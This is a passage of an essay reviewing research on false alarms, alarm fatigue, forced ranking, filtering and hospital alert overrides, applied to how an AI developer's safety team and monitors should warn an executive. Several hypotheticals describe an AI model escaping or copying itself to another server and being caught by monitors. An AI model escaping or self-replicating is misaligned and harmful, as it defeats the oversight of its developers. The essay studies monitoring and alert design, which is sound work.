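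The company could let a team exceed its quota in an emergency if the team accepts a review afterwards. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes something similar for unwanted email, where the sender puts up a bond of a size the recipient sets and risks losing it. A safety team might put up part of its next quota as the bond. A team that used the exception only for good reasons would then lose little, whereas a flat charge would take as much from it as from a team that abused the exception.

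The review has to judge each call by what the team knew at the time. Just above the engineer's 5 percent threshold, about 19 of every 20 justified calls turn out to be false alarms. If reviewers penalized those, engineers would soon stop calling. But if reviewers never found fault with any call, the exception would become another "urgent" label with no quota.

Despite these difficulties, the exception is probably worth having. It gives teams more room in a bad quarter, and if five teams use it in the same week, the executive has a reason to look for a common cause.

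### Forced ranking

A company can avoid guessing the right number of marks by making each team rank its issues. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show why a reader may believe a ranking when she would not believe a score. A professor who calls every student excellent can still be credible about which of two is better, because ranking one higher means ranking the other lower.

Suppose a team has two issues, with severities of 0.8 and 0.4, and wants the executive to do as much as possible about both. If she let the team choose the scores, it would give both a 1. If she learns only their order, and all severities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, her best estimates are two-thirds for the first and one-third for the second, and she responds in proportion. If the team's benefit from each issue is the issue's severity times her response, an honest ranking gives it 0.67 in total and a reversed one 0.53,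 so it ranks them honestly. The argument requires only that both sides gain more from a stronger response when an issue is more severe, even if they disagree completely about how much to do overall.

When there are many independent issues, a ranking gives the executive almost as much information as honest scores would. For example, an issue ranked 20th out of 200 is very likely to be near the 90th percentile of severity. Unlike a quota, a ranking also doesn't require her to commit to a rule in advance.

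A team with a favorite issue may still rank it too high. If the executive knows about a small bias, she can allow for it, but a large one can make the comparison worthless. Rankings among issues that the team cares about equally remain credible. A team may also prefer to hide part of its ranking. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a professor has three students, and the middle one is unlikely to get a job if employers see the full order. The professor does better by presenting the top two as equals. A safety team might say its top three issues are tied for the same reason, so the company would have to insist on a strict order.

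Rankings also fail to reveal factors that affect every item. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider an analyst who ranks stocks whose values depend partly on the whole market and partly on each company. However many stocks the analyst ranks, the order reveals only how the companies differ. Similarly, a ranking of 20 issues could look the same in a quarter with one urgent issue as in a quarter with eleven. The team would have to state separately how serious the issues were overall, and it could exaggerate that.

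Rankings from different teams are also hard to combine. If ten teams each rank their own warnings, the executive has ten top-ranked warnings and no way to tell from the lists which to read first. Someone has to compare warnings across teams before they reach her.

### Leaving things out to help the reader

Whoever compares the warnings must also decide how much of each to pass on. Withholding some information can sometimes improve the executive's decision, even though she could skip what she doesn't need. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser who wants the reader to make the best possible decision but ignores the effort it takes her. If there is only one issue, full information is always best, because the reader can only learn more or less about it. With several issues, she also chooses which ones to learn about, and her choice may save effort at the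 expense of the decision. Withholding some information can then lead the reader to concentrate on the rest.

Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), uses the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The answer to each question is true, false or uncertain, and the student scores higher the closer his answer is to the correct one. Confusing true with false is a much worse mistake than confusing true with uncertain. By the paper's formula, the student stops fully separating true from uncertain once attention takes a certain amount of effort, but he will still try to tell true from false until it takes four times as much. When attention takes fairly little effort, but still too much for him to learn everything, the teacher should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes more effort, she should present only the positive or negative side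 of the uncertain ones. In both cases the student learns less than the teacher knows, but more than he would have if she had told him everything.

UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarizes a related economic model, in which the sender should give a firm recommendation when the right action is clear and full details when it is not. This would suit the engineer's phone call, since "halt all runs" is enough if she is certain the AI model has escaped, and the executive needs the evidence if the engineer has doubts. But the clear cases in the economic model are also the ones with the highest stakes, so the executive would get the least detail when a mistake would do the most harm.

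### Who controls the filter

These models justify withholding information when the sender and the reader want the same decision. Lipnowski and colleagues point out that a sender who wants a different decision has reason to withhold information both to direct the reader's attention and to bias her choice. The reader may be unable to tell which reason explains an omission. The engineer could leave out the four earlier false alerts to keep the executive focused on a possible escape. She might sincerely believe that this helped, but she would be depriving the executive of the best reason for doubt and making much of the decision herself.

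Someone who filters warnings for many teams has more of this power. If a chief of staff chooses which ten warnings the executive reads, she cannot overrule him on the rest, because she doesn't know about them. If he answers to the head of a product about to launch, he has a reason to hold back warnings that would delay it. Even a gatekeeper with no stake in the decision may serve the reader badly. In Anderson and de Palma's model, a company that sells access to readers eliminates the congestion, but it sets the price to maximize its profit and ignores the nuisance to readers. It often lets through too few messages, and can let through too many if readers find them annoying enough.

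An organization can keep the warnings that the filter holds back and have someone else check a sample. But random checks often miss serious concerns when those are rare. If 8 of 390 withheld warnings are serious, a random check of 20 has only about a 35 percent chance of finding any of them. The people who raised the concerns can do better, because they know which ones worry them most. The organization can tell them when the filter has held back a warning and let them appeal directly to the executive, with each appeal reviewed afterwards like an emergency exception.

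## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and on the wording of warnings

Filters, quotas and appeals determine which warnings reach the executive, but she may not act on the warnings she receives. Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly false alarms reduce compliance. Psychologists have measured this, usually by asking students to watch a screen with the help of an alarm that is sometimes wrong.

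### The cry-wolf effect

In experiments collected in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. Participants waited for an electric shock, with three successive warnings over the three minutes leading up to it. They could protect themselves at any time before the shock, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning appeared.

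Breznitz wanted to know how false alarms affected both fear and protective behavior, and used this habit of acting early to design an experiment that might separate the two. The distinction matters because a company needs its staff to act on warnings whether or not they are afraid. An engineer who no longer worries when her pager goes off can still follow a rule to pause the test after 30 minutes.

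Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with cockpit alarms of three levels of urgency. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 percent responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

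Matching is usually a poor strategy. If three alarms in four are true and nothing distinguishes them, someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for someone who responds to all of them. When only one in four is true, ignoring them all is right more often than matching but misses every real problem. If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, responding to all of them is better.

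People also match when money is at stake and there is no pattern to find, according to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016). But many of them rated the better strategy as superior once they read a description of it. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive habit that people can override if they stop to think. With a written rule, such as "respond to every page of the highest severity," the engineer would not have to think it through at three in the morning.

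The results from Bliss and colleagues also change Roulston and Smith's calculation, which in its simplest version set the compliance rate equal to the threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 65 percent of the warnings issued above a 30 percent threshold come true, so people who match their compliance to the warnings' accuracy would comply 65 percent of the time. For any threshold t, (1 + t)/2 of the warnings come true, and the share of all losses averted is (1 + t)/2 × (1 − t²). The best threshold is then about 33 percent, compared with 58 percent in Roulston and Smith's version, and it averts 59 percent of losses instead of 38 percent. Raising the threshold still helps, but much less than in their version.

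Matching would also make the strict list better than the loose one in the example of the 400 concerns, even for an executive with unlimited time. She would respond to 16 percent of the warnings on the loose list and 55 percent of those on the strict one. If she could not tell which warnings were real, she would deal with about 1.1 serious problems from the loose list and 2.6 from the strict one.

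### Acting on an alarm and relaxing when it is silent

A reader may be able to check an alarm herself instead of simply obeying or ignoring it, but checking takes time. She may also check when there is no alarm, if she suspects that the system misses things.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated these two kinds of trust. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is relaxing when it is silent. The engineer complies when she gets out of bed for her pager and relies on it when she goes to sleep. In principle, false alarms should reduce only her compliance, and missed events should reduce only her reliance.

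*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm. The other three had a voice alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect.

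| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time to a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

In the group with false alarms, 56 percent of alarms were true, about the same share as in the safety team's strict list. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. They still accepted 93 percent of the true alarms and only 35 percent of the false ones, which suggests that they checked the gauge before answering. The cry-wolf effect may therefore mainly delay responses when people can check whether an alarm is true.

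False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet in those periods they followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm or no alarm, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses affected only reliance. The miss-prone alarm seldom sounded, but when it did, students responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm.

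Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more easily. This difference would be larger at an AI developer, where the executive hears about every false alarm she investigates but may never hear about a miss. She could come to distrust an overcautious safety team and trust one that misses a great deal. If false alarms made her doubt the team in general, she might also start asking other people for accounts of the models, which would take up the attention the team was supposed to save.

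The experiment had only eight students in each group, and each faulty alarm made only one kind of error, at a very high rate. A real monitor makes both kinds, so its users would have more trouble knowing which to guard against. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right.

### When an alarm is worse than none

The students with false alarms were worse at detecting failures than those with no alarm. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon looked for the level of reliability below which an alarm is worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites that work for a threshold of around 75 percent. Below it, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. Both faulty alarms in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were right in 60 percent of trials.

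This threshold is easy to misuse when serious problems are rare. With 8 serious concerns among 400, the safety team's strict threshold classifies 98 percent of concerns correctly, but so would a monitor that never raised an alarm. A better measure is d′, which does not depend on the base rate. An aid that correctly classifies 75 percent of serious cases and 75 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.35. Both of the team's thresholds have a much higher d′, about 2.6, even though five in six warnings on the loose list are false. A list with many false alarms can therefore be useful, provided the reader weighs each warning appropriately.

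In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a person could gain by combining an alarm with her own judgment perfectly. If she and the alarm each have a d′ (sensitivity) of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is instead 0.5, they reach 1.08, and if it is 2, they reach 2.06, so in both cases the pair does little better than its better member alone. When one is much better than the other, a small error in how much she trusts the alarm can outweigh the benefit of combining them.

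These figures assume that the person's evidence is independent of the alarm's. An engineer who checks an AI monitor's alert by reading the same log the monitor used will often make the same mistakes, so her check adds less. It would add more if she looked at information the monitor doesn't have, such as whether anyone had changed the tool's configuration that evening. If a monitor became clearly better than its human reviewers, the company might do better to pause the test automatically and have them review the case afterwards.

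### Problems that rarely occur

An executive who has never seen a real emergency may not recognize the first one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem in 2005 by asking people to search for targets in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007) in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

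Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people were seeing many of the rare targets, but only after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects. People missed 10 percent of the tools when 50 percent of the pictures contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. Half of the participants could press another key to change their previous answer, and they missed only 10 percent of the rare tools.

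An executive clearing a queue quickly could make the same mistake. One remedy would be to let her reopen a warning for a few minutes after she dismisses it, as easily as she dismissed it. If she spends half an hour on each warning, though, habit is a less likely cause of error. Fleck and Mitroff make the same point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They cite a study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

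Later evidence suggests that rarity affects careful readers too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them apart from other things, but they required much stronger evidence before reporting one. This effect did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The analysis probably overestimates the average effect, because small studies found larger effects than big ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

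Demanding stronger evidence when problems are rare is partly correct, as the formula for the best threshold shows, but a reader should demand less if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The danger is that a long quiet period changes how much evidence she demands without her considering the harm a miss would do.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to count milder cases as the real ones become rarer. An executive who hears promptly about each false alarm might therefore become harder to convince, while a safety team that never learns the outcome of its warnings might slowly lower its threshold for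 issuing them, and each would then think the other unreasonable.

People also seem to miss rare kinds of problems even when they often see other kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players in a search game spotted 92 percent of forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, an executive who has handled dozens of outages and data leaks may still fail to recognize a model that is copying itself to another server.

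Practice with feedback can help people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in one picture in ten. Adding 50 practice pictures with feedback to the 250 real ones increased the share of real targets that the students found, whether the practice came in a single block or at intervals. In another experiment with two targets, T and O, practice with one did little to improve detection of the other. Airports already use a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into scans of travelers' bags and telling the screener about them immediately afterwards.

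A company could run drills on the same principle, but they would mostly prepare the executive for emergencies that somebody had thought to include. They would also take up her time, and if she could not tell drills from real warnings, she might start treating every warning as a drill. For the most serious warnings, a second reader may be a better use of resources. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. However, Becker and colleagues note that experiments have had mixed results on whether double reading reduces the effect of rarity.

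### Recommendations, words and numbers

Most of these alarms signal only that something is wrong. A written warning can also include how likely the problem is and what to do about it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested both kinds of information. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. They made this choice many times, so they could learn how often the advice was wrong.

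False alarms only moderately reduced people's willingness to follow the advice. Including the probability of freezing made the warnings more effective (InsuranceNewsNet: *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*). One explanation is that a probability makes a false alarm less damaging. If the roads stay clear after a forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice, people have little reason to think the forecast was wrong, but they may feel misled if the forecaster said only "salt the roads."

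Experiments with similar choices between a small certain cost and a large possible loss suggest that a recommendation alone is better than a probability for persuading people to carry on as normal. It is worse for persuading them to take precautions, because an unqualified call to act loses credibility each time it proves unnecessary. A message with both gets most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk led to the recommendation does not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

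This qualifies the economic model in which the sender should give a firm recommendation when the right action is clear. "Halt all runs" is quick to read, but if the engineer is wrong, the executive will be less likely to believe her next warning. "Halt all runs; I think there is a 10 percent chance that the model has escaped" takes a few seconds longer to read, but it prepares the executive for the likely outcome that the model has not escaped.

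With a number, the executive can also apply her own threshold, as Roulston and Smith recommended. A 10 percent chance would justify halting the runs on a quiet night but not during another emergency, and the engineer may not know which situation she is in. Intelligence analysts face the same difficulty when they write for officials, and have often used words such as "possible" or "likely" instead of numbers. If the engineer writes that an escape is "possible," one executive may take that to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent, leading them to make opposite decisions on the same evidence. Words also make it harder to check afterwards whether the sender's judgments were good.

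Numbers are a problem too when the sender has little basis for them, as may happen. The engineer has seen four false alerts and no real ones. If she knew nothing else, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, would put the chance that the fifth is real at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 percent. Her knowledge of the tool might reduce that to 2 percent, and another engineer might say 10. She can give a range and the main reason for it: "between 2 and 15 percent; the last four were a configuration error, but nobody has changed the tool since we fixed it." That is still short enough to read out over the phone, and the executive will know what to ask about.

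The weather experiments probably overstate how much numerical probabilities help. Participants who salt the same roads night after night can learn whether events forecast at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, whereas an executive who gets six warnings a year has to trust the engineer's estimate.

### Tornado warnings outside the laboratory

Laboratory sessions are short, and mistakes have little consequence for the students who take part. Unlike an executive about to launch a product, the students also have no reason to want an alarm to be false. Hospital studies of nurses' response times cover working shifts with real patients, but nurses hear far more alarms than executives do. American households under tornado warnings are in some ways a closer match for an executive, because they get few warnings, have other things to do and could die if they ignore a real one.

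About 75 percent of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). If households took shelter only as often as warnings prove true, they would respond to just a quarter of them. That would be a serious mistake, since sheltering usually takes only a few minutes.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter used differences in false-alarm rates across the United States to explain how many people tornadoes killed or injured from 1986 onward. They found strong statistical evidence of a cry-wolf effect. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with a higher-than-average false-alarm rate. By then, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Simmons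 saw merit in this, even though their skill had not improved and they were missing more tornadoes.

Surveys found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared the answers of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States with their counties' records. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

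The two results can both be right. Casualty records show what happened to people, but a high false-alarm rate may reflect something else that makes tornadoes deadlier, such as storms that are hard to see on radar. In surveys, researchers ask people directly what they did, but people may say they took shelter when they only looked out of the window. The surveys also covered only one region, where people may be familiar enough with tornadoes to take every warning seriously.

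The survey results show that people outside a laboratory may have little idea how often warnings are false. Bliss's students could match their responses to the alarm's reliability because they knew roughly how reliable it was. A household cannot easily do this, since a correct warning may look like a false alarm when the tornado misses the house by five miles. An executive has much the same problem, so a safety team that cuts its false-alarm rate from 80 to 50 percent may get no credit for it. The team could attach its record to each warning, for example "of our last 20 calls at this level, 9 were real."

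## What hospital records show about alarm volume and response

Hospitals know far more about their warnings than households know about tornado warnings. Bedside monitors and prescribing software log each alert, so researchers can count the warnings staff receive and examine what staff did next.

### The number of alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco medical center during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

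Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The alarms they checked were only half a percent of the total, and 45 percent of those checked came from one patient, whose heart gave weak electrical signals. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Even a correct alarm may not need action. Drew and colleagues confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

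Some of the alarm volume had simple causes. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, about 211 an hour. The patient's heart rate hovered just above the hospital's standard limit of 130 beats a minute, and the nurse did not raise it. A safety team with too many alerts should likewise look for one badly configured tool before raising the threshold for everything.

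With this many alarms, staff can miss some of them. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Doctors get a different kind of warning when they order drugs. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and is the source of the often-quoted override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Rates have stayed high since. According to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, and other recent studies found rates of 91 to 96 percent.

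### What an override means

Suppose prescribing software raises 1,000 alerts, and 50 of them ought to change the prescription. A doctor who reads every alert and always judges correctly will override 950, or 95 percent. A doctor who reads nothing and overrides 95 percent at random will have the same override rate, but will act on only two or three of the 50 that matter. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to review the patients' charts and decide which overrides were mistakes.

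Doctors often have information that alert software doesn't use, such as how a patient has tolerated a drug before. Isaac, Weissman and Davis (2009), in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, found that if a patient had taken the drug before, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 3 percent of the odds for a patient who had not. If clinicians would normally accept one alert in ten, they would accept about one in 300 for patients who had taken the drug. Overriding these alerts is often sensible, because taking two drugs together without trouble is some evidence that the combination is safe for that patient. It is less sensible if the dose has gone up or the harm builds slowly.

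It is hard to tell from a log why a doctor overrode a repeated alert. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, almost a third of the drug alerts a typical clinician received repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 99.9 percent of the repeats, while those who had accepted the first overrode 58.4 percent. A doctor who has decided that a combination is safe for a patient has little reason to decide differently a month later, but the log would look the same if the doctor had stopped reading the alerts.

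Override rates also depend on who reads the alert. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can prescribe, accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts in these clinics, compared with 0.2 percent for physicians. The gap remained after Ancker and colleagues allowed for differences between the two groups' patients. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may find the alerts more useful because they have had less training in pharmacology. Similarly, a junior engineer may learn something from an alert that is obvious to whoever built the monitor.

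High override rates can still be harmful. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which experts identified which overrides of interaction alerts were mistakes. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of less critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of crowding out than any override rate, because it is based on mistaken overrides rather than all overrides.

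### More reminders, fewer acceptances

Researchers disagree about whether people override a larger share of alerts when they get more of them. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no such relationship across the studies they reviewed, and neither did a later study cited by Ancker and colleagues. But comparing hospitals is a weak test, because their software and patients also differ.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who all used the same software. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over 430,803 visits. Those who got more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8 percent of them, and the rest accepted 26.7 percent. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that acceptance fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder per visit.

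If the extra reminders caused the fall in the acceptance rate, sending more of them can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. When each added reminder lowers the rate by 30%, two reminders per visit lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one (2 × 0.7). Three lead to 1.47 times as many, but four lead to only 1.37 times as many, and six lead to about the same number as one.

The peak is only roughly three reminders, because the margin of error on the 30 percent runs from 18 to 40 percent, so the peak could be anywhere from two to five. The calculation also assumes that each extra reminder has the same proportional effect and that all acceptances are equally valuable. Still, the typical clinician in these clinics may already have been near the point where another reminder would not have helped.

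Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, so the rate had almost no room to fall. Repetition seemed to reduce acceptance by a similar proportion, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, and the number of drug alerts per visit had no detectable effect. An organization that doesn't examine its data until readers reject 99 warnings in 100 can no longer tell from its log whether a new alert lowers acceptance further.

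A safety executive gets far fewer than 4,000 reminders a year, so evidence from lower volumes is useful. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients could recall what a message said fell by 41 percent for each additional message per week. This suggests that volume can matter even when people get only a few messages a week, although forgetting a message is different from ignoring it when it arrives.

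### How quickly nurses come

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87 percent of alarms about a patient's condition in the intensive care unit and 99 percent on the general ward.

The researchers then looked at alarms that could have signaled a threat to the child's life and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door, and counted the same child's alarms from the previous two hours that had needed no action.

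| Unit | Alarms needing no action in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response | 90 percent answered within | Response time estimated by a statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
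| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

Response times estimated by the model tripled from the lowest band to the highest in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The ward's median did not rise steadily. Most of the slowdown came from a minority of very long waits, with a tenth of alarms in the highest band going unanswered for more than an hour. The differences between the middle and top bands could be due to chance, since few alarms fell in the top bands.

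Bonafide and colleagues adjusted for some nurses being generally faster than others. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for anything else, such as how ill the child was or how busy the nurse was, either of which could produce the same pattern. On a busy afternoon, nobody has time to settle a restless child or fix a loose sensor, so the alarms continue, and nobody has time to respond quickly to the next one either. Alarms and delays then rise together even if the alarms have had no effect on the nurse, in which case silencing them would not make her respond faster.

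Workload can also hide a real effect. A nurse may stay close to a very sick child who sets off many alarms, and so respond quickly despite being tired of the alarms.

Even if the earlier alarms slowed the nurse down, her slower response may have been reasonable. If a child's last 80 alarms all came from a loose sensor, the next one probably does too, and another patient may need her more. The response times are also imperfect, because a nurse who came in to give medicine counted as having responded to the alarm. Some of the long waits may reflect how often nurses visited the room for other reasons.

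Another study, which Bonafide and colleagues cite, found that nurses responded more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of adult orthopedic patients who set off the most alarms. The result fits the same pattern, but patients with many alarms may differ from the others in ways that affect how quickly a nurse comes.

The team at the children's hospital published a larger study in 2017. It used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times depended on how long the nurse had been working, how serious the condition was and how many patients each nurse had. The 2015 study was too small to adjust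 for factors like these.

HealthExec reported that the researchers later suggested chronic exposure to alarms may matter more than short-term exposure. This implies that the two-hour alarm count explained little once they had more data, so the steep rise in the table probably overstates how much recent alarms slow nurses down.

An AI developer that studied its own on-call engineers would face the same problem. Engineers tend to get more pages on nights when several systems are failing, and they are also slowest to answer on those nights. The company would need to record what else each engineer was handling and compare nights with similar workloads before concluding that the number of pages slowed the responses.

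### Where an alert gets lost

Response times and override rates do not measure what happened in the reader's mind. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* and identified several points at which an alert can fail.

Doctors did not notice some alerts at all, mainly icons and flags that did not interrupt their work, though one doctor also described alerts in general as "part of the furniture." They recognized the type of other alerts by title, color or layout and closed them without reading the rest: "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel." In other cases, doctors had read the alert properly the first time and relied on that judgment from then on. Some alerts were so unclear that working out what they meant was exhausting, and some doctors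 eventually gave up and dismissed them.

The software would log all of these as overrides or as no response. Only the doctor who had read and judged the alert had actually overruled it, and even that judgment might have been about a different patient. A company would have the same difficulty finding out why an executive rejected a warning. Some doctors thought that having to give a reason for an override made them at least skim important alerts. Others picked any reason that seemed plausible, because nobody had taught them how to respond.

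Many of the doctors found dismissing alerts quickly efficient rather than tiring, and some found an alert useful as a prompt even when they overrode it. The alerts that consistently wore them out were those that took a long time to understand. A slow response can therefore mean careful reading or a badly written message, and a fast one can mean expertise or inattention. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring their behavior.

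The doctors minded alerts that were irrelevant, repeated or bunched together, and those that came on top of pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. They rarely complained about the total number of alerts. They also paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team. One said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job." That is a reason not to copy a warning to several executives, even if they all have time to read it.

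Some doctors started reading alerts again after making a mistake, but they soon went back to clicking through them. New doctors also picked up the habit by watching their colleagues. If executives joke among themselves about the safety team's emails, a newcomer may stop reading them too.

One weakness of the interviews is that doctors could not describe alerts they never noticed. The doctors were also volunteers, and Newton and colleagues did not compare their accounts with the software's logs.

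### Disagreement about what to measure

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues found that many of the 32 publications they reviewed gave no full definition. Their own working definition includes both repeated exposure to alarms and a weaker response to them, so researchers who use it cannot test whether exposure causes fatigue.

In the review by Michels and colleagues, most studies that measured fatigue used questionnaires, and only six observed behavior or measured alarms directly. The findings on workload, shifts and experience were contradictory. Some researchers found more fatigue at night and others during the day, while long experience was associated with more fatigue in one study and less in others. Michels and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so readers cannot tell from the review which results to believe.

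Surveys of nurses are similarly mixed. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who reported more alarms that needed no action also reported more fatigue. But these alarms, loss of trust and the silencing of alarms together explained only about a fifth of the differences in fatigue between nurses. Exhausted nurses may also remember more alarms than rested ones. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

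Michels and colleagues also list proposed remedies, including staff training, better sensors, alarm limits tailored to each patient, standard protocols and software that filters alarms. Their evidence does not establish which remedies work best, or whether a hospital should start with the alarms or with staff working conditions.

### The cost of new monitors

Wearable sensors can now check hospital patients' vital signs continuously, whereas nurses used to check them every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 that examined alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and 4 mixed. Common complaints were false alerts, interruptions and alerts with no clear guidance on what to do. Some hospitals turned alarms off or avoided using them because nurses had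 previously been unable to cope with the volume.

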